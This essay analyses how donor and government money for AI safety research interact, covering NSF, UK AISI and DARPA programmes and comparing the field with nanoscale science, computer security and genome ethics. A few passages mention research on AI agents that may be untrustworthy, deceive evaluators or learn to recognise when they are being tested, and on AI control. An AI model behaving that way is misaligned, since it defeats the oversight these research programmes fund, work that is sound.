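The method assumes that both subjects would have grown equally without donors. That is doubtful, because donors choose subjects they expect to become important, and officials may later notice the same subjects for the same reasons. Nobody seems to have tried the method for AI safety, and public spending data are too rough for it. The best breakdown of NSF's awards relied on a sample with only a few robustness and safety grants a year.

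The remaining evidence concerns who proposed individual programmes, when talks began, who paid, and what the agency did once the donor's money ran out. It reveals crowding in more readily than displacement, because agencies rarely announce programmes they have decided not to open.

Economists have mostly studied the opposite effect, of public money on private money. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) suggests that federal money attracts other money. It used NSF's survey of university research spending and estimated that a 1 percent increase in federal funding went with increases of about 0.4 percent in funding from nonprofits, 0.5 percent from industry and 0.2 percent from state and local government.

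That result can't be assumed to hold in reverse. Federal grants pay for laboratories and staff, which make a university more attractive to other funders, whereas a donor's few million dollars add almost nothing to what an agency can already do. A grant from either source could also serve as a recommendation to the other, since it shows that a funder has examined the research and approved of it, but an agency with its own reviewers has less need of a donor's opinion.

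### Open Philanthropy's $5 million for NSF

The clearest case of private money attracting public money is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, to be distributed to researchers. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. If that total included the donation, NSF would pay three quarters of the cost.

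NSF issued the call on 27 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the programme, says it followed "a year of negotiation", so the talks probably began by early 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have prompted them. The excitement about ChatGPT may still have made the programme easier to approve.

How much public money the donation attracted depends on what NSF would have spent on such a programme without it.

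| NSF's spending without the donation | NSF's planned spending with it | Effect of the donation on NSF's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15 million | Crowded in $15 million |
| $15 million | $15 million | None |
| $20 million | $15 million | Displaced $5 million |

The forum post supports the first row, since it calls Open Philanthropy's support "essential" to creating the programme. But the post was also a thank-you to Open Philanthropy, so it may overstate how much that support mattered. NSF was already spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research and could have afforded the programme alone. Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million a year probably helped more by giving NSF a reason to start the programme than by adding to the budget.

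Even if the donation did crowd in $15 million, it may not have increased public spending on research as a whole. Congress sets NSF's budget, so the money for a new programme usually has to come from something else NSF would have funded, in this case probably other computer science research.

NSF's call covered some of the subjects Open Philanthropy cared about. NSF wanted researchers to prevent behaviours including "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the main worry of many AI safety researchers. It invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models and excluded projects that would make systems safer only by improving their general performance. Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

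In its call, NSF planned to make about nine awards a year, up to five of them worth as much as $800,000 each and up to four worth as much as $1.5 million each. It slightly exceeded this plan in the first round, awarding $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000. That is almost seven times the average project grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and enough for a professor to employ several people.

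Most of the winning projects resembled research that agencies already supported. Researchers at Princeton planned a system to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. A group at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study electric power systems, and another at the University of Virginia would test autonomous vehicle software in rare but realistic situations. Only two of the 11 were clearly about AI that generates text or other content. One was a Harvard project on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed in part to align AI with human values.

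Open Philanthropy may therefore have attracted less public money for its own priorities than the total suggests. This is a predictable drawback of working with an agency that uses peer review, since Open Philanthropy could influence the call but NSF received proposals from whoever was interested. Some of the other projects may still help. For instance, a University of Wisconsin team would develop ways to detect data unlike a system's training data, which also matters for advanced systems.

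NSF also made awards after the second deadline, which was in January 2024. CPS-VO, an online network for researchers who work on computer-controlled machines, lists two that began that October and run for three years. One is on testing and repairing self-driving software for near-collisions, and the other is on combining two approaches to machine learning.

NSF has since archived the call, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists no successor. If the donation had convinced NSF that AI safety needed a lasting programme, NSF would probably have continued it with its own money. Researchers can still apply to general AI programmes, and NSF later faced the threat of large budget cuts, so the end of the call doesn't prove that NSF had lost interest. But the agency's dedicated spending lasted about as long as the donor's agreement, whereas federal support for molecular biology grew after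 the Rockefeller Foundation left.

### Britain's Alignment Project

In Britain, private money followed public money. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, began the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) describes a global fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £12 million increase. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate the whole fund was about $36 million.

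UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* names 16 supporters. Five are government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four are companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), and the rest are mostly charities and investors, including Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave 21 percent of the total, so public money can't have been more than 79 percent. It may have been much less, but AISI has not published what each of the other supporters gave.

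Coefficient Giving is not on the list. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller philanthropic fund, is on it but joined after the government had started the project. The companies and charities may have given because AISI had already found reviewers and was going to run a competition. If so, their gifts are an example of the effect Lanahan and colleagues measured, in which public money attracts private money.

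The project combined an agency's procedures with some of the help donors give applicants. More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. AISI staff assessed every application, chose 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then judged the full proposals, and a board made the final decisions. Sixty projects, about 7.5 percent of those that applied, received an average of about £450,000 each.

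The winners show that public money can fund research well outside the agencies' earlier work on robustness. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep an advanced AI system under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on ways to make the results of training easier to predict.

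Donors may have contributed more expertise than money. Bengio, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter and the Berkeley computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser sit on the advisory board. It also includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a laboratory that has depended on Open Philanthropy's grants. Without donors, fewer people would have spent years on these problems, and AISI would have had more trouble finding advisers and applicants. That would be a kind of crowding in even if no donor had offered the government money, but it is much harder to measure than a joint budget.

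The money was not steady. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August UK AISI had closed applications and said, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Applicants who had planned on the summer round had to look elsewhere or wait, as did students who had planned to apply for the Future of Life Institute's fellowship.

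AISI also has smaller programmes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes 20 projects on the risks AI poses to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, and a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund's timetable allows roughly eight to ten weeks from application to decision, which is slower than Coefficient Giving's fastest grants but well under the six months NSF aims for. Public funding therefore does not have to be as slow as NSF's.

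### AI Forge and national security

The newest American programme has little visible connection with philanthropy. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that sets standards for AI. The agencies named the programme AI Forge.

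DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants, explains that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need more reliable AI than companies have a commercial reason to develop. It draws on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The programme therefore began with military and intelligence needs that companies were not paying to meet. Any influence donors had on the decision is not obvious from the agencies' account.

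Yet many of the research problems are familiar from AI safety. The section on control distinguishes systems trained towards the wrong goal from those that learn a goal that works in training but fails in a new situation. It calls for secure environments for AI agents, built on the assumption that the agents may not be trustworthy, and for tests that give useful results even if an agent has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Redwood Research had developed an agenda for AI control by 2023, largely with donors' money.

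Donors may therefore have helped produce ideas that the military later found useful. Foundation leaders such as Cynthia Friend see a similar role for philanthropy. But AI companies had also studied many of these problems, and eight companies attended the workshop, so the agencies could have learned the same ideas from them.

NSF says the programme has 15 research challenges, which the organisers will review every six months. It plans to combine university researchers with the companies' models and computing power. The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition, but a Governing Council chooses the winners. AI Forge lets each university submit one abstract of up to five pages. The council invites some teams to present their plans at a "Pitch Day", then makes its final choice. Projects last 12 months, and each leader must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

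Granted AI expected awards of $750,000 to $3 million, but the programme capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million plus computing costs. Only universities and military academies can apply, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Independent AI safety organisations can take part only as partners of a university. These rules leave out much of what donors built, because many of their grantees are nonprofits outside universities and many of their researchers are not American.

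AI Forge had 129 participating institutions in late August 2026, but no active projects or published results. DARPA mentions a strong response from universities but no awards. Even if all 129 institutions won the maximum of $1.5 million, their grants would total $194 million, a little over half of what Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. AI Forge could still give university researchers access that donors find hard to provide, including to the companies' most advanced models and to officials who will use the results.

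### Did governments overtake donors in 2023?

According to a tally of AI safety funding posted on an online forum in 2026, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But the individual grants it lists total about $415 million from philanthropic funders and $339 million from governments, which puts philanthropy ahead overall. The government figures are also less comparable with grants than they appear.

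| Public body | Amount in the tally | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | Initial £100 million budget, plus the whole Alignment Project |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | Planned budget of one programme |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | Five-year budget |
| NSF | $20 million | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, including Open Philanthropy's $5 million |
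| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | Four-year budget |
| US AI safety institute, DARPA and EU AI Office | $29.8 million | Various budgets and grants |

Budgets announced by Britain, Canada and Australia make up about three quarters of the government total, and some of that money will take years to spend. These budgets also pay for staff and testing, not just grants to outside researchers. Canada's institute has a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten Canadian projects that received $100,000 each, or $1 million in all.

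The tally's claim about 2023 relies mainly on the British institute's first £100 million, about $125 million at the tally's exchange rate. If that counts entirely towards 2023, it exceeds the roughly $80 million that Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave to AI safety that year. But the tally also puts the institute's yearly budget at about £50 million, or $63 million. Adding $10 million a year for NSF's programme gives $73 million, slightly less than the three funds gave. The institute was only just starting in 2023, so it may have spent less than £50 million that year.

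The philanthropic total has problems too. SFF's $144 million includes grants to causes other than AI. But the tally includes only $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, while its separate estimate from annual totals is about $305 million. Using the higher figure, without adjusting SFF's, would widen philanthropy's lead from $76 million to about $204 million.

By 2025, private funding was well ahead of the government funding in the tally. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year, more than the tally's government total for all years combined, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Under a broad definition of AI safety, however, NSF's ordinary computer science grants for robustness and safety may already have matched donors' spending before 2023. The tally leaves out most of these grants.

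Governments became significant funders of the narrower field after 2022, but donors then increased their spending much faster. This pattern fits a common cause, since rapid progress in AI gave both reasons to spend more. It is also weak evidence against donors having displaced public funding on a large scale, because public and private spending rose together, though public spending might have grown more without the donors.

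### Where displacement could happen

The rules of some public programmes could lead private money to displace public money without anyone intending it. UK AISI asks applicants to the Challenge Fund to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is a sensible way to avoid wasting public money, but it excludes projects that a donor is already willing to pay for. The government then saves its money or spends it on something else.

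In 2016, Karnofsky likewise warned donors against funding work that seemed a natural fit for another funder. If donors and governments both follow this rule and each expects the other to pay, a good project may get nothing. If they talk to each other, they can divide the work or share its cost, as Open Philanthropy and NSF did. A joint programme also makes it easier to see what each funder contributed.

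Displacement would matter most for subjects that donors fund generously. An official with a limited budget could reasonably ask why taxpayers should support alignment research when one donor plans to spend over $1 billion in a year. The second round of the Alignment Project was cancelled while Coefficient Giving was rapidly increasing its grants. That timing is consistent with displacement, but also with an ordinary budget decision or a staff shortage, and AISI has not said which was the reason.

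### Staff who moved between governments and donors

People have moved in both directions between donor-funded work and government. For example, a small grant from Manifund helped prepare Joseph Bloom for his later job at AISI, while Geoffrey Irving left AISI, where he was chief scientist, to run an organisation funded by a donor.

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director in December 2023. He officially started in April 2024. One reason he gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination on AI was important and lacked resources. He thought governments were well placed to improve it.

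In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He would start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise AISI. He called AISI his favourite job so far and thought that working "in government" had become easier in many ways as the institute produced results. Nothing in his account suggests that he left because public research had failed.

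He had, however, changed his mind about where good research could happen. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. At AISI he came to think that independent researchers could do much more than he had assumed, partly because the companies' safety teams tended to pursue a narrow range of ideas. In his view, some of AISI's work was good because the institute was part of government, and some because it was an independent group of talented people. Donors can fund a group like that, but they can't give it a government's authority.

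*Resolution (fka Sequent)* introduces the new organisation. Its founders include Irving and two other members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of the team planned to join. That team had run the Alignment Project, so the departures may have made a second round harder to organise, though neither organisation has said so. The founders say they did not join an AI company because they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves too difficult, and to try approaches the companies neglect. They do not give a similar explanation for leaving government.

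Coefficient Giving granted Resolution up to $160 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, which supported 60 teams. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the decision took six weeks and that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that Manifund's regrantors had helped start. Private money followed public money for the other three, who had worked for the British government.

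Such moves can also cause displacement that doesn't appear in budgets. Resolution pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its recruitment may make the shortage worse. If public bodies and donor-funded organisations compete for the same few people, more private money can leave a public programme with the same budget but fewer people able to run it. In his farewell, Irving invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job when he was about to start hiring for a competitor.

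## AI safety's growth compared with fields built on agency grants

AI safety can usefully be compared with three American research fields that grew mainly on public grants. Nanoscale science, which studies and makes structures up to about 100 nanometres across, became a national initiative in 2001. NSF opened its first named programme in computer security the same year. Research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genomics (ELSI) has received a fixed share of the government's genome budget since the early 1990s. These fields developed mostly in universities, while AI safety researchers work mostly in nonprofits and companies and publish much of their work online without formal review. Donors are responsible for part of that difference, but AI companies would have drawn researchers away from universities regardless of who funded the field.

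### Nanotechnology with and without Drexler

Staff from several federal agencies began meeting in November 1996 to discuss their plans for nanoscale research. According to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), they became an official working group in 1998, held workshops, and published a survey of laboratories around the world. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Lane and Kalil (2005) report that his proposed budget would have raised federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to $495 million in one year. The agencies received $464 million for 2001 and about $605 million for 2002.

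Part of this growth was relabelling. Officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30 percent of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from existing spending that agencies had reclassified or moved. For 2003 the government requested another $105 million, but officials said that only NSF and NIH were asking for new money. Those two agencies' requests rose by a combined $24 million, so new money accounted for at most 4 percentage points of the 17 percent increase. The Future of Life Institute worried about researchers who described old work as AI safety, and agencies can relabel whole budgets in the same way.

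The initiative also planned ten university centres and networks, each with about $3 million a year for five years, renewable once for another five. Funding of that size and length lets a university hire professors. Gallo (2009) describes how NSF has gained support among academics by giving more grants, paying for research facilities and building centres on campuses. Researchers at these centres have a reason to defend the budget when politicians threaten it, but they can't guarantee growth. By 2005, Lane and Kalil were complaining that the government's commitment had flattened.

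Nanotechnology had a privately supported programme before the government took it up. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines, called assemblers, that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He later chaired the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted the idea. Muehlhauser found that philanthropists did much to sustain this programme, known as molecular nanotechnology, over the following decades. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, without Drexler nobody would have heard of nanotechnology and the government would not have spent billions on it.

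Very little of that money, if any, reached Drexler's programme. The initiative mostly funded chemistry and materials science, and Muehlhauser reports that it largely excluded Drexler. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, told Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" had removed a study of building things atom by atom from an early version of a nanotechnology bill. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended some exploratory experiments, but according to a later essay in The New Atlantis, the government had not funded those either. Drexler argued in an open letter to the president that molecular machines should be "a central priority" of the initiative, because short-term projects were taking the resources.

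Muehlhauser suspected that Drexler's supporters had antagonised chemists the way cryonics advocates antagonised biologists, though he was very unsure how much this mattered. A simpler explanation is that molecular assemblers may not be feasible. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* questions whether a lack of money explains the lack of experiments, and private donors were free to pay for them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether experts reject an idea because it is bad or because its supporters are rivals.

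Drexler's experience shows that public money allocated in a new field's name can go to neighbouring fields instead. NSF's 2023 programme on safe learning systems had a milder version of this problem, as most of its first awards went to projects on vehicles, robots and power systems. But AI safety's donors had also supported established academics such as Stuart Russell, so when governments became interested, some of the people they consulted already worked in the field.

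### Computer security finds a public funder

Computer security in 2001 resembled AI safety in 2015 in some ways. Nextgov's *More cybersecurity study 'crucial'* (2001) reports that William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told Congress that October that only 100 to 200 people were doing serious research on it. No agency considered the subject its responsibility. As a result, Wulf said in testimony reported in Computerworld's *Experts*, agencies had funded small, sporadic projects, and nobody had questioned assumptions about security that dated from the 1960s. He thought researchers needed sustained funding more than large sums.

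Eugene Spafford, who ran a large security centre at Purdue University, gave the same committee figures from 23 universities. He reported in his written testimony, *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford*, that the universities had produced 20 doctorates in security over three years, and that only some of the new graduates wanted to become professors. Colleagues told him that agencies had closed programmes just as they were beginning to understand a problem. One federal competition that year had received 133 proposals for $5 million and funded nine. The Senate had then removed the next year's money, so some of the nine would not be able to finish.

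NSF announced its Trusted Computing programme on 5 September 2001, six days before the terrorist attacks that made Congress much more interested in security. The programme added $5 million to the roughly $20 million a year that NSF already spent on the subject. Testifying for NSF in *Hearing On*, Strawn (2002) said that about 120 teams had asked for more than $80 million. Reviewers thought almost half the proposals deserved funding, but NSF could afford only about a tenth. Strawn considered the shortage of professors perhaps the most important problem, because graduate students would have few paid places without professors' projects.

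Congress responded with a 2002 law that authorised nearly $600 million for NSF's work on computer security. An authorisation only sets what Congress may later provide, and NSF's spending grew more slowly than that figure might suggest. In 2004 the agency combined several smaller efforts into a programme called Cyber Trust. The programme's budget fell by almost a third, from $35 million in 2005 to $24 million in 2006, then rose to $34 million in 2007 (NSF 2009). Across all its programmes, NSF spent $96.7 million on security in 2008.

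By early 2009 Cyber Trust had more than 400 projects under way, led by 387 researchers. In 2008 it received 399 proposals, which 189 reviewers assessed in 17 panels, and it funded 82 of them at an average of about $400,000 each. Wulf had been able to find at most 200 serious researchers in the field, and this one programme now had nearly that many reviewers.

NSF replaced Cyber Trust with Trustworthy Computing in 2009, and later replaced that with Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. In that programme's tenth year, NSF put its total at more than 3,800 awards. NSF celebrated 20 years of security programmes at a conference in June 2022. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) transcribes a panel there, in which researchers discussed what the field had learned. Each security programme that closed during those years had a successor, whereas NSF's programme on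 safe learning systems has none listed.

### A fixed share for genome ethics

James Watson led NIH's part of the Human Genome Project when it began. In October 1988 he told reporters that some of its money would pay for research on how the project might affect society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH asked for proposals in March 1989. NIH first set aside 3 percent of its genome budget for this research and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, which shared the project, agreed to 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. By September 1991 the NIH programme had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. Congress made the 5 percent share a legal minimum in 1993.

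*Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) reports that the ELSI budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18 million in 2013. That is about 11 percent a year before inflation. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the 2023 budget at $23.5 million, so growth slowed to less than 3 percent a year after 2013. Because the ethics budget followed the genome budget automatically, nobody had to persuade Congress each year to fund ethics.

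However, the same institute paid for both genome research and the study of its dangers. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a book on behavioural genetics that the programme's advisory group had planned. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused his institute of interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but thought its autonomy needed some limits. Andrews's temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted the group to be independent and suggested splitting the money equally between genome science and its social consequences. The remaining members resigned after an outside review recommended a new structure.

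According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later research ethics programme, James Watson once said of the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, "It kept us from being attacked". The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that truly independent criticism was impossible because the programme was part of the project. AI safety researchers whose donors own shares in AI companies have a similar problem.

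NIH ran a scheme to fund ELSI research centres from 2004 to 2024. Anstice (2024) counts 11 full centres, each with roughly 10 to 25 investigators and 4 to 10 years of funding. Of the centres' 165 key staff, 21 percent came from medicine, 16 percent from law and only 4 percent from genetics. Most had a home discipline to return to, which may be why ELSI was slow to become a separate field. After a quarter of a century of NIH funding for ELSI, *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* still described it as "starting to emerge as a field in its own right".

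### The milestones side by side

The table gives the year each field reached some common stages of growth. "By" means that the field reached the stage in that year or earlier.

| Milestone | AI safety | Nanoscale science | Computer security | ELSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated grants | 2015 | 2001, as a national initiative | 2001, at NSF | 1989 (first call) |
| Conferences | 2015 (Puerto Rico meeting) | By 1999 (workshops) | 1980 (yearly symposium) | By 1991 (ten meetings) |
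| University centre | 2016; FHI, with a broader subject, in 2005 | 2001–2002 | By 2001 | 2004 |
| Support for doctoral training | 2018 | 2001, within the initiative | By 2001 (scholarships) | 2004, through the centres |
| Government programme | 2023 | 2001 | 2001, at NSF | 1990 |

Landwehr presented *History of US Government Investments in Cybersecurity Research* (2010) at the security symposium's 31st meeting, so the symposium began in 1980 if it met every year. NSF's computer security scholarships were open to undergraduates and graduate students, who had to work for the federal government for at least two years afterwards. The Buterin fellowship's condition on fellows' later careers therefore has a public precedent, although the NSF scholarships directed people towards one employer, while the Buterin pledge discourages fellows from joining some employers.

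The point at which a new field has journals is harder to date, because its researchers can publish in those of an older field. ELSI researchers, for example, could publish in existing bioethics journals. AI safety researchers can publish at machine learning conferences and in machine learning journals, but many choose not to.

Donors reached several of these stages quickly. AI safety had a dedicated university centre a year after its first grant competition and doctoral fellowships two years later, whereas NIH took 14 years to open ELSI centres. AI safety funding also compares well with agency spending on the smaller fields. NIH and the Department of Energy spent about $76 million on ELSI over roughly ten years to the end of 1999. The three main private funders gave AI safety about $80 million in 2023 alone, eight years after the field's first competition. That is close to the $97 million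 NSF spent on security seven years after it opened Trusted Computing. These sums are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the earlier ones larger.

US agencies were already spending $255 million on nanoscale science in 1999, before the National Nanotechnology Initiative existed. No AI safety donor gave that much in a year until 2025. Governments that consider a field important to the economy can start funding it at a level that private donors take a decade to reach.

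These four cases can't show which kind of funding makes a field grow faster, because the fields differed in much more than their funders. Computer security already had a conference and some military money, nanoscale science had thousands of chemists and physicists to draw on, and ELSI depended on the success of the genome project. AI safety grew while AI was becoming one of the most valuable industries in the world. Successes are also easier to find than failures, for both agencies and foundations. Drexler's programme in molecular nanotechnology had private support too, and it hardly grew. The difference in growth between it and AI safety is at least as large as any difference in the table between privately and publicly funded fields.

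### How many people, and where they work

In September 2025, a member of an online forum posted a count of about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and related work. The same person had estimated 400 in 2022. That would be growth of about 40 percent a year, but some of the increase comes from more thorough counting. In the 2025 list, non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022 employ about 290 people, but the 2022 estimate for all non-technical work was 100. Either those organisations had nearly tripled in size or the earlier estimate had missed many of them.

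The growth curve for technical researchers is more reliable because it uses one list for every year from 2010 to 2025. Their number grew by about 21 percent a year, doubling about every three and a half years, with most of the growth after 2020. Wulf counted 100 to 200 security researchers in late 2001, and NSF counted 387 project leaders in early 2009. By those figures, security research would have grown by 9 to 20 percent a year. The comparison is rough because Wulf and NSF were counting different things, and NSF left out students and anyone without one of its grants. Still, it gives little reason to think that donors enlarged their field much faster than an agency enlarged a similar one.

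The fields differ more clearly in where people work. The 2025 list does not sort technical organisations by type, but most are easy to classify. The table leaves out three closed organisations and a duplicate entry for an active one.

| Type of employer | Technical researchers, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent groups | 269 | 44% |
| Companies | 163 | 27% |
| Universities | 131 | 21% |
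| Government | 51 | 8% |

The list understates the university share. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that it gave his centre 10 people when about 18 worked there on technical AI safety. He also pointed out that it misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. If the true number of university researchers were twice the number listed, their share would be 35 percent, still well below half. The company figures are also estimates, and the count includes some employees of training programmes who do little research.

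Computer security and ELSI had no group of independent nonprofits comparable to AI safety's in their early years, at least judging by the people who gave evidence to Congress or led the ELSI centres. This is partly because agency rules favour universities, where a professor who wins a grant already has a post, students and colleagues in other subjects. AI safety donors, by contrast, could pay five people to rent an office and start work.

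### Publishing without journals

AI safety researchers often publish first as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Some publish mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI risk, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the field's work appears in each place, so the evidence is mainly researchers' accounts of their own habits. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, interviewed several researchers.

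David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Critics worry most about the first answer, because if researchers write only for colleagues, people who doubt their assumptions are unlikely to check the work. The Alignment Forum can make this worse, because newcomers must earn the trust of existing members to join, and a job in AI alignment is not enough.

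Critics can point to two problems. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent known methods because they do not follow its conferences. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming in AI systems with ape language experiments from about 50 years ago, and warned that people who already expect a system to deceive them may read too much into its behaviour, especially when most of the papers come from a few overlapping groups of authors. Neither shows how often AI safety papers are wrong, or whether journals would have caught the mistakes.

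Researchers reply that they can't wait for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new systems. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers at all. Reviewers at machine learning conferences are also unpaid and overworked, and so many have handed their reviews to chatbots that one major conference formally condemned the practice. A forum discussion can be more detailed than such a review, and it starts within hours.

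This is a good argument for publishing early, but a weaker one for avoiding review. Researchers can put a paper online the day they finish it and submit it to a conference afterwards, as many in machine learning do. Readers then avoid the three-month delay, though the authors still spend time on formatting, revisions and replies. It is harder to avoid the effort of explaining the work to people who do not already accept its premises, but the field most lacks criticism from those people.

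University-based fields with reviewed funding can also be insular. An outside review of ELSI in 2000 criticised the narrow range of voices in its research and recommended including people from other disciplines. *Grand challenge* (Greenbaum, 2013) repeats the complaint that academic ethicists know too little about how industry works. AI safety researchers have the opposite weakness. Many have worked at an AI company or know people who do, but they have less contact with academics who might find their assumptions strange.

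### What the AI companies would have changed anyway

Researchers throughout machine learning put papers online first, and many have read the important ones before a conference begins. Researchers funded by an agency to work on AI safety would have had the same habit, so the donors did not create it. Donor funding made more difference to the use of forums. Many researchers would have read LessWrong under any funder, but fewer could have built a career on it with agency funding, because professors usually need reviewed papers to win jobs and grants, while researchers at a donor-funded nonprofit need only convince the donor.

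Company jobs would also have attracted safety researchers whoever funded the field. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond a university's means. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers believe they must join a company to study the most advanced systems, though some employees say their access is little better than an academic's. Spafford found in 2001 that many new graduates in computer security did not want to be professors, even though federal agencies were the main funders of that field's academic research.

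Most of the 27 percent of technical researchers who work in companies would probably have worked there even if an agency had funded the field instead of donors. Google and others were already spending heavily on AI, and a company selling powerful systems needs some people to make them reliable. Donors did influence the companies, however, by backing OpenAI's launch and investing in Anthropic.

The nonprofits owe more to the donors. If an agency had paid the same researchers and every nonprofit researcher had taken a university post, universities would employ about 65 percent of the technical field, and companies would still employ 27 percent. That shift is an upper limit on the donors' effect, because some nonprofit researchers would have joined companies, some had no interest in a university, and others would have had trouble getting hired by one. AI Forge's limits on nonprofits give an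 idea of how restrictive an agency's rules can be.

It is hard to tell how much of the growth in the number of people working on AI safety was due to donors. Applications to MATS, a short research training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, which suggests that interest in AI safety grew much faster than the number of places. The success of AI products probably produced much of that interest. Donors then determined how many applicants could train and find work outside AI companies. A public agency with a similar budget could have done the same for university students. Before about 2020, there were fewer applicants and fewer company jobs, so donors probably had more influence over who could work on AI safety at all.

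An agency might have brought in more outside criticism, because its researchers would have needed to persuade reviewers from other parts of computer science. But it could not have protected researchers who joined companies from restrictions on publishing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Spafford similarly complained that companies funding university research on computer security wanted quick results and restricted what academics could publish. He considered government grants the main alternative. In AI safety, researchers who wanted freedom to publish could turn to donors years before an agency offered a dedicated programme.
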